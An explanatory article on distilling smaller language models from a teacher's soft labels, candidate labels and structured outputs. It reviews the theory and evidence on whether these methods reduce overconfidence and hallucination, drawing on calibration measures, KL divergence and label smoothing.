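# Training smaller models on a teacher model's soft labels, candidate labels and structured outputs to reduce overconfidence and hallucination

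## What are distillation, overconfidence and hallucination?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and developers use distillation mainly to get a compact model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Some researchers also hope that if the teacher's outputs contain more information than the answers alone, the student might be less overconfident and hallucinate less. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are right. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the supplied text does not support.

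Higher accuracy, less overconfidence and less hallucination are separate goals. A student model can answer more questions correctly and still be just as overconfident, and a model whose confidence matches its accuracy can still make many false statements.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

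$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. Two tokens with logits 2 and 0 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at $T=1$, but 0.62 and 0.38 at $T=4$.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy. For a single known answer, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, 0.70 gives 0.36, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

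### What a teacher can supply

Suppose a model has to classify the question "What is the pH scale?" by the type of answer it calls for. The task comes from *Learning Question Classifiers* (Li and Roth, 2002), which divides factual questions into six broad types: abbreviation, entity, description, human, location and numeric value. The paper uses this question to show that the boundaries between types blur, since the answer could be a definition (a kind of description) or a number. The annotators still gave every question exactly one label. A teacher model could respond in any of the following ways (the numbers are invented).

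| Form of supervision | Teacher's output for "What is the pH scale?" |
|---|---|
| Hard label | description |
| Soft label | description 0.70, numeric value 0.25, entity 0.03, abbreviation 0.01, human 0.005, location 0.005 |
| Candidate annotation | description or numeric value |
| Structured output | label: description; evidence: "What is"; explanation: the question asks for a definition; confidence: 0.7 |

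The hard label puts probability 1 on one type and 0 on the other five. The soft label preserves the teacher's uncertainty, so it might reduce a student's overconfidence. A developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities to get a soft label, but needs only the teacher's text to get candidate labels or structured outputs. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained candidate labels with two kinds of prompt: one asked the teacher for a label plus other possible labels if it was unsure, and the other asked for all possible labels at once. The candidates have no weights, so the student's training has to determine which one is right. A structured output may include a confidence figure, but the teacher writes that figure as text, and it may not match the probabilities the teacher computes.

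Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the word "distillation" in this sense in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They credited Rich Caruana's group with the earlier idea of compressing many models into one. They argued that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. Such small probabilities hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and his colleagues raised the temperature of both models during training and set the student's back to 1 afterwards.

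On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the researchers' large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly after they raised its bias towards that digit by an amount chosen using the test set. The soft labels on other digits had evidently carried some information about what a 3 looks like. All these results count errors, so they are evidence about accuracy but not about calibration.

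### Two ways to measure disagreement

To train on a soft label, one averages the cross-entropy over the teacher's probabilities. Write $q(a)$ for the teacher's probability of answer $a$ and $p(a)$ for the student's. The loss is then $-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a)$. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out, this splits into two parts: the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot change, and the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the forward KL. Exchanging the two models gives the reverse KL:

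$$\text{forward: } \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when student and teacher agree exactly, but they penalize different mistakes. Suppose one student gives "description" a probability of 0.98 and splits the rest evenly over the other five types. A second student gives description 0.55, numeric value 0.20, location 0.20, entity 0.03, and abbreviation and human 0.01 each. Against the teacher in the table, the first student has a forward KL of 0.87 and a reverse KL of 0.30, while the second has a forward KL of 0.20 and a reverse KL of 0.57. The first student's forward KL is high because it gives almost no probability to the teacher's second choice, a mistake that reverse KL penalizes less. The second student's reverse KL is high because it gives a fifth of its probability to location, which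 has almost no probability under the teacher.

The difference between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL spreads the student's probability over both peaks and the gap between them, while reverse KL concentrates it on a single peak. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, link the first outcome to hallucination, because the student gives probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher's distribution. Reverse KL avoids this but makes the output less varied. It also fails to account for alternatives that the teacher favours but the student never samples, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes. In the pH example, then,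 reverse KL has the better claim to prevent hallucination, but it also penalises the overconfident student less.

### Distilling whole texts

Sorting a question into a category takes one decision, but writing an answer may take hundreds, each depending on the tokens before it. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) applied distillation to text generation, specifically machine translation, and distinguished two versions.

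Word-level distillation applies the soft-label loss at every position in a text, so the student learns the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Sequence-level distillation has the teacher write a complete text and trains the student on it as if it were the correct answer. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible texts, but there are far too many to sum over, so Kim and Rush used only the single best translation that a search procedure could find. In one German–English measurement, that translation had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Even so, sequence-level distillation produced better translations than word-level distillation from English to German.

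Sequence-level distillation amounts to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers generated by the teacher. SFT trains a model further on example answers, treating them as hard labels. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, lists "soft distillation" as another name for the word-level method and "hard distillation" for the sequence-level one.

With both methods, the student always continues text that somebody else wrote during training, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues addressed this problem with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each position. Their method works with either direction of KL. Later work often uses the reverse direction and reduces how much of the teacher's output is needed. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026),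 for example, compares only the top 16 tokens at each position.

The teacher does not have to be a larger model. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model serves as both teacher and student, but the teacher is given privileged context, such as the correct solution, that the student will not have when it is deployed.

### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. In the standard illustration, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Since real confidence scores rarely repeat exactly, researchers sort the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

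$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and ten at 0.6, and gets six right in each bin. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.3 in the first bin and equals it in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. The overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.75 − 0.60, which is also 0.15. The two figures are equal only because no bin is underconfident. If the second ten answers had 0.3 confidence, with six still right, the two bins' errors would cancel and the overconfidence gap would be zero, but the ECE would rise to 0.30.

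The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the original example it is 0.285. A model that gave all twenty answers a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. One that gave the twelve right answers a confidence of 1 and the eight wrong ones a confidence of 0 would score zero on both. Unlike ECE, the Brier score therefore improves when a model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

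None of these measures can substitute for accuracy. A model that guesses birthdays at random, with a confidence of 1/365 in each guess, is almost perfectly calibrated even though almost all its guesses are wrong. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on the same 100-class dataset and found that the more accurate one was worse calibrated. The newer, 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the older, 5-layer network's confidence closely matched its lower accuracy.

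The teacher's 0.70 for "description" in the table is a computed probability, while the "0.7" in the structured record is text. A model can generate the characters "0.7" with near certainty, but the probability of those characters doesn't indicate whether the label is right. In longer answers, token probabilities can understate the model's confidence in a fact. If a correct fact has ten equally good phrasings, each may have a low probability even though the model would hardly ever generate a different fact.

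A model's stated confidence can far exceed its accuracy. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, stated a mean confidence of 0.897 on science questions but answered only 31.0% of them correctly. The difference, 0.587, is its overconfidence gap. Its ECE was also 0.587, which means it was overconfident at practically every confidence level.

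### Two kinds of hallucination

A faithfulness hallucination is a statement that the supplied source text does not support, while a factuality hallucination is a false statement about the world. If the structured record for the pH question quoted the words "how many" as evidence, that would be a faithfulness hallucination, because the question does not contain those words. If an explanation added that the pH scale measures temperature, that would be a factuality hallucination. A summary can be faithful and still false, because a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats its mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or external reality.

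### Why training and scoring reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace hallucination to two stages of a model's making. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They compare generating true statements with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid, and prove that a model which does badly at the second must do badly at the first:

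$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is wrong. On the right, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate from using the model's probabilities to sort valid statements from random false ones ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false plausible statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For example, no pattern links people to their birthdays, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the subtracted fraction is small. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts, even if the training text has no errors.

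Cross-entropy training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, so a model that predicts text well will also make errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already reached this result for a simpler setting. But $\delta$ concerns the probabilities a model assigns to possible statements, checked at a single threshold, and a low $\delta$ is a weaker requirement than a low ECE. The theorem does not imply that honest confidence in answers causes hallucination. Hallucinations are also not inevitable after pretraining, because a model can decline to answer.

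Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom decline to answer because of how they are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human preferences also contributes, because annotators often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one and the reward model learns this preference.

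OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a research summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24% right.

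Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$ the penalty is nine points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Their argument about the incentives in current scoring is sound, but it is less clear how much of the hallucination in today's models those incentives explain. They ran no experiment that changed the scoring and retrained a model, and the two models in OpenAI's comparison differ in much besides how often they guess.

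The pretraining argument applies directly to distillation. Kalai and colleagues extend their bound to models that respond to prompts, and mention distillation as a case where the training examples are prompt-and-response dialogues. Even if all the teacher's answers were correct, a student fitted closely to them would still make errors about arbitrary facts the answers did not cover.

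## Why should soft labels make a student less overconfident?

A soft label can limit a student's confidence because of the way cross-entropy changes the student's scores. Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that score. Write $q_k$ for the target probability of answer $k$, $p_k$ for the student's probability and $z_k$ for its logit. Softmax makes $\log p_k$ equal to $z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the target probabilities add up to 1, so the loss is

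$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k q_k z_k$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$, and the second term contributes $-q_i$. The gradient is therefore the student's probability minus the target probability:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i$$

If a student gives "description" a probability of 0.98 for the pH question, the gradient under the hard label is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, so training raises the score for "description" further. Under the teacher's soft label of 0.70, the gradient is 0.98 − 0.70 = +0.28, so training lowers the score.

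With a hard label, the gradient shrinks as the student grows more confident but never reaches zero, because softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only when the gap between scores is infinite. If the other five question types share the remaining probability equally, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of 6.2, 0.999 requires 8.5 and 0.9999 requires 10.8. A soft label's gradient reaches zero at a finite gap. For the pH question, this happens when the student's score for "description" is $\ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03$ above its score for "numeric value" and 4.9 above its score for "location".

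Guo and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2017 to explain why modern image classifiers were overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence. Late in training, one 110-layer network's probabilities for test images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Larger networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though the researchers did not claim to have proved causation. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides a trained network's logits by a single number chosen on held-out examples. On CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), this cut a 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 without changing any of its predictions.

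### Softening the teacher, the student or both

Temperature changes a model's confidence but not its ranking of the answers. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. In the standard method, distilling a student at a high temperature does not make it less confident than its teacher.

Because Hinton and colleagues softened both models during training, the gradient becomes $\frac{1}{T}(p_i - q_i)$, with both probabilities computed at temperature $T$. At very high temperatures, it is proportional to the difference between the two models' scores, once each set has been centred on zero. The gradient reaches zero when the two softened distributions agree, which happens only when the gaps between the student's scores equal the gaps between the teacher's. When the student's temperature returns to 1,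 these equal gaps give it the same confidence as the teacher, so the high temperature does not make the student more cautious.

The result is different if only the teacher is softened. The student has to produce the flattened probabilities at its own normal temperature, so it learns smaller gaps. For a teacher with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a student that fits its targets perfectly ends up as follows:

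| Softening at temperature 2 | Student's scores | Student's probabilities in use |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Teacher only | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |

Zheng and Yang (2024) studied the teacher-only version in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* and proved that it amounts to the usual distillation loss plus a term that rewards the student for spreading out its probabilities. Its students were more accurate than those from standard distillation for all 13 teacher–student pairs they tried on CIFAR-100. The students' outputs were also more spread out in the three pairs whose entropy they tracked.

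Zheng and Yang also compared a small network trained on hard labels with the same network after standard distillation. Compared with hard labels, distillation made the network's outputs more spread out at a temperature of 1 but more concentrated at a temperature of 4. This is probably because a small network trained on hard labels can't fit 100 classes with near certainty, while a distilled one copies the wide score gaps of a larger network that can. They did not measure calibration here, and distillation also tends to make such networks more accurate, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified. Still, the experiment shows that soft labels do not always lower confidence.

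Lower confidence is not always better. If the teacher is already calibrated at a temperature of 1, softening only the teacher's outputs will make the student underconfident. This softening makes more sense when the teacher is overconfident.

### Do hard labels cause overconfidence?

The argument from the gradient covers one question with one label. Suppose instead that the training data contain 100 questions that the student cannot tell apart, and that annotators labelled 70 of them "description" and 30 "numeric value". The average gradient for "description" is then $p - 0.70$, the same as a soft label of 0.70 would give. Each hard label pushes the student towards certainty, but the two kinds of label push in opposite directions and balance when $p$ is 0.70, the true proportion.

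Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) prove that this holds generally in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*. If the student is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and the loss is averaged over the whole population of possible examples, then hard labels and the true probabilities lead to the same best model, which outputs the true probabilities. So with enough data, cross-entropy on hard labels rewards calibration.

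The classical explanation for overconfidence in networks trained this way is overfitting. A real training set usually contains each context only once or a few times, and a large network can tell almost all of them apart. For a context seen once, the "average" label is a single outcome, so the network can lower its training loss by predicting that outcome with near certainty. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out the apparent paradox that temperature scaling repairs a network's calibration by minimising the same loss the network was trained on. Overfitting would explain this, because temperature scaling adjusts one number on fresh data and so has little room to overfit. The paper adds that overfitting is probably not the full explanation, since in theoretical work on logistic regression, calibration does not get steadily worse as the number of parameters grows.

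Pretrained language models provide evidence that hard labels alone don't cause overconfidence. Pretraining uses hard labels throughout, because the target at each position is the one token that actually came next. Yet *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models, which have had only pretraining, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. They sampled several answers to each question, used another model to group answers with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

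Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretrained models are calibrated because pretraining leaves no easy way to reduce the loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its top answer on those questions. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. The claim that pretraining finds these adjustments is a plausible conjecture. It requires the model to be able to predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering, which is consistent with the theory, or after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which optimises a reward instead of cross-entropy.

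Evidence on whether post-training worsens calibration is mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than their base versions and identifies post-training as the root cause. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three. For example, tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.066. Post-training often combines SFT with reinforcement learning, so neither comparison isolates the effect of hard labels.

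*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) provides a cleaner case. It applied task-specific SFT to models that predict users' next "like" in Luxembourgish data. The fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.0056, close to perfect, and a three-billion-parameter model reached 0.0087. Hard labels did no visible harm in this case. They are risky when a model has the capacity and training time to memorise individual outcomes.

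### Soft labels as less noisy targets

If overconfidence comes from fitting single outcomes, a soft label helps by replacing the outcome with an estimate of the probabilities behind it. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) formalize this in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*. They treat a hard label as a random draw from the true probabilities, so it is right on average but noisy in any single case.

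Suppose the true probability of "description" is 0.70 and the student already outputs 0.70. A hard label of "description" gives a gradient of −0.30, and any other label gives +0.70. These gradients average to zero, but each example still moves the student away from the right answer. A soft label of 0.70 gives a gradient of zero every time. Menon and colleagues prove that, for any fixed student, the average loss on a training sample varies less from sample to sample when the targets are the true probabilities than when they are hard labels. The variation is equal only if the labels are not random or the student's loss is the same for every possible label. Morad and colleagues add that a student trained on the true probabilities can fit every training example perfectly and still be the best model for new data. A student that fits hard labels perfectly is often overfitted.

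Developers often combine the teacher's soft label with the hard label from the dataset. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) interpret the teacher's probabilities as prior information about the student's. On this view, a soft label with weight $\lambda$ acts like $\lambda$ extra observations of the same example, divided in the teacher's proportions. With a weight of 9, the pH question has one real label of "description" and nine imaginary labels, 6.3 of which are also "description". The student's resting point is therefore 7.3 out of 10, or 0.73, whereas the hard label alone would push it towards 1.

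The benefit should be largest when data are scarce. Menon and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on artificial data with known true probabilities. With few examples, training on those probabilities gave clearly higher accuracy than training on hard labels, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew. Hinton and colleagues saw a much larger effect in speech recognition. With 3% of the training data, hard labels gave 44.5% accuracy on test data, and the researchers had to stop training early to keep it from falling. Soft labels gave 57.0% without early stopping, close to the 58.9% that hard labels achieved with all the data. Less noise explains only part of this gain, because the teacher had been trained on the full dataset and its labels carried information from the 97% that the student never saw.

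Real teachers don't know the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues bound the resulting error as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde R - R)^2\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\bigl[p_t(x)^{\top}\ell(x)\bigr] + O\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert_2\Bigr)^2$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the student's average loss on $N$ examples labelled by the teacher, and $R$ is its expected loss on the real task. $\ell(x)$ lists the student's loss for each possible answer, $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution and $p^*$ is the true one. More examples shrink the first term but not the second, so extra teacher-labelled data will not correct errors in the teacher's probabilities. Morad and colleagues similarly conclude that, during training, the advantage of soft labels shrinks as the teacher's estimates get noisier, until hard labels are no worse.

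The formula contains the teacher's probabilities but not its accuracy, and in practice better probabilities can matter more than higher accuracy. Menon and colleagues built artificial teachers with the same accuracy but with probabilities distorted to different degrees, and the undistorted teacher produced the most accurate student. They also trained teachers of 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

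*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes an analysis in which distillation, even from an ideal teacher, cannot beat direct training when there are more examples than parameters, but can when there are fewer. This fits the noise argument, since a model with more parameters than examples has the most freedom to fit individual outcomes.

Most of these experiments measured the student's accuracy, not its calibration. There is some reason to expect calibration to improve too, because the theory concerns the cross-entropy loss, which penalises unjustified confidence. But this is a prediction that depends on the teacher's probabilities being close to the true ones.

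### Softening without a teacher

Label smoothing is a cheaper way to avoid a target of 1. It mixes the hard label with equal probabilities for all $K$ answers:

$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for the others. With six question types and $\alpha = 0.1$, the labelled type gets 0.917 and each of the others 0.017. Training therefore stops pushing the scores apart once the labelled type's score is 4.0 above each of the others. But the target is equally soft for an ambiguous question and an obvious one, and for the pH question it gives "location" the same probability as "numeric value". In the terms of Menon and colleagues, smoothing adds some bias but reduces noise.

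Even this crude softening can reduce overconfidence a great deal. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared it with temperature scaling, and the ECEs were:

| Task | Hard labels | Hard labels, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet (1,000 image classes) | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

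Label smoothing also seems to work when language models are instruction-tuned. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that it improved calibration with minimal loss of accuracy. A study that compares soft labels only with hard labels therefore can't show whether the teacher's knowledge improved the student's calibration or whether any softening would have done so. Such a study also needs label smoothing and temperature scaling as baselines.

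Researchers sometimes describe distillation as label smoothing adapted to each example, and Fang and colleagues list both this and better calibration among the reasons distillation works. The description is accurate when the student's temperature is 1, but Zheng and Yang's experiment at a temperature of 4 shows that it fails when both models' outputs are softened.

Label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher even though it improves the network's calibration. Müller and colleagues found this on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with hard labels and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student's error was 0.91%. Smoothing trains a network to score all wrong answers equally, so examples of the same class end up with nearly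 identical scores. The teacher's scores no longer reflect that one 2 looks like a 3 and another like a 7. A teacher therefore needs probabilities that capture such differences between examples, as well as good average calibration.

Later work disputed how general this result was. A 2021 study by Shen and colleagues found that smoothed teachers do no harm, because smoothing also moves similar classes, such as two breeds of poodle, further apart inside the network. In *Revisiting Label Smoothing & Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) traced the disagreement to the distillation temperature. At a temperature of 1, the student inherits the wider separation, and on ImageNet a smoothed teacher produced the best student. At higher temperatures, the student's internal representations of similar classes move back together, and its accuracy drops quickly.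 Chandrasegaran and colleagues recommend using a smoothed teacher only with a temperature of 1, based on students' accuracy, not their calibration.

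## Do soft labels reduce hallucination in language models?

In theory, soft labels reduce hallucination by making a student model less overconfident, and therefore less likely to make unsupported statements. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* and tested the idea on language models. They found small improvements in the faithfulness of summaries, but their experiments do not show that lower confidence caused these improvements.

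### The summarization experiments

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned their students on Dolly, a collection of instructions with human-written answers. The loss combined cross-entropy on the hard label, which was the next token in the training text, with a distillation term that compared the student's probabilities with the teacher's. A weight, $\alpha$, set the balance between them. If the soft label has a share $\alpha$ of such a loss and the temperature is 1, the student is in effect learning from a blended target:

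$$\text{target}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\,q_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for all others, and $q_k$ is the probability the teacher gives token $k$. With equal shares, if the teacher gives the token in the training text 0.70, its target is 0.85. The blend therefore limits the student's confidence, but less strictly than the soft label alone would.

The researchers compared distillation with ordinary SFT for three teacher–student pairs. They tested the students on CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM, two collections of news articles with reference summaries, and scored the results with three automatic metrics, including one for "factual consistency" and one for "factual rate". The factual consistency scores on XSUM were:

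| Teacher → student | SFT | Distillation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B → 7B | 73.8 | 76.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B → 8B | 79.2 | 80.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → 7B | 76.0 | 77.6 | +1.6 |

All three students improved, but only by about two points, and the metrics conflict. The Llama-2 student had the largest gain in factual consistency, yet its factual rate on the same dataset fell from 91.2 to 89.7. Nguyen and colleagues had no human ratings, so whether distillation made this student hallucinate less depends on which metric one trusts.

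The published spreads cover runs with different learning rates and batch sizes, so they indicate how much each method depends on its training settings, not whether a two-point difference could be chance. Repeating the same settings with different random seeds would test for chance.

These scores measure faithfulness, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine factuality. An appendix reports results on two question-answering tests, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, for much smaller students of 350 million to one billion parameters. But the paper scores the answers by how much their text overlaps with a reference answer, which is a poor test of facts because "launched in 1989" shares most of its words with "launched in 1998". The results were also mixed, and one student, OPT-350M, got worse on TruthfulQA.

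### Was lower confidence the reason?

Another appendix measures models' confidence before and after fine-tuning on hard labels, but doesn't measure a distilled student's confidence. So the study can't show that soft labels lowered confidence in these models, let alone that lower confidence improved the summaries.

Other explanations are plausible. The teachers were two to nine times larger than their students and may have been better at summarizing, in which case their probabilities would have taught the students to summarize better. The Llama-2 experiment also used text written by the teacher, so its results are harder to attribute to the soft labels alone. A label-smoothing baseline would help separate these effects from the effect of lower confidence.

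Later descriptions can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists the method as an example of distillation and describes its purpose as reducing overconfidence and encouraging "better factual grounding". Nguyen and colleagues hoped for both, but they didn't measure either in a distilled student of the size they used for summaries.

An experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) shows that soft labels can also prevent some factual errors without softening the model's predictions. The researchers studied how models forget facts during fine-tuning, and counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had previously answered the same question correctly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other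 facts it had known. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on the test facts fell about 15 percentage points from its peak. When they left the new facts out of training, accuracy held steady.

Kaplan and colleagues then added a distillation loss. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model, saved after one pass through the known facts. With this loss, the drop was only about 2 points, and the student learned the new facts almost as well as before. But the distillation temperature was 0.5, which makes the targets sharper than the teacher's normal probabilities, so lower confidence is unlikely to explain the smaller drop.

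They attribute the benefit to less interference between similar facts. In one test, they taught the model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. After a million such facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with realistic names but by no more than 4 with identifiers. If the model had been learning to guess or running out of capacity, accuracy should have fallen substantially in both cases. The distillation loss kept the model's internal representations of the test facts about as stable as training on identifiers did.

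Training on hard labels can also give this kind of protection if only the model's attention layers are updated. On Alpaca, a more realistic instruction dataset, this method reduced factual accuracy by 0.9 points from the peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 7.4 for ordinary SFT. Distillation may also have helped Nguyen and colleagues' students by limiting the damage from fine-tuning, though their teachers were separate, larger models and nobody has tested this.

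### Unsure of the wording or unsure of the fact

Soft labels could lower a language model's confidence without necessarily reducing its false statements, because a model can have low confidence in the wording of an answer and high confidence in the fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes the question of when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, which was on 1 October 1998. A correct answer could begin with "BSkyB's", "The", "It" or "On", so a good teacher model spreads its probability over several first words even though only one date is correct.

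One model might answer this question by dividing its probability equally among four phrasings, all with the right date. Another might always use the same phrasing but divide its probability equally among four dates, one of them right. Entropy, $-\sum p\ln p$, measures how spread out a distribution is. Over complete sentences, it is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for both models. Over dates, it is zero for the first model and 1.39 for the second. The first model's sampled answers are always right, while the second's are wrong three times out of four.

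Farquhar and colleagues estimate entropy over meanings, which they call semantic entropy, by sampling ten answers to a question, grouping those that imply each other and computing the entropy over the groups. They tested how well it predicts errors in 30 combinations of models and tasks, measuring the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and ordinary entropy over token sequences averaged 0.691.

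On the BSkyB question, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as unsure. It also can't detect the error when a model gives the same wrong date every time.

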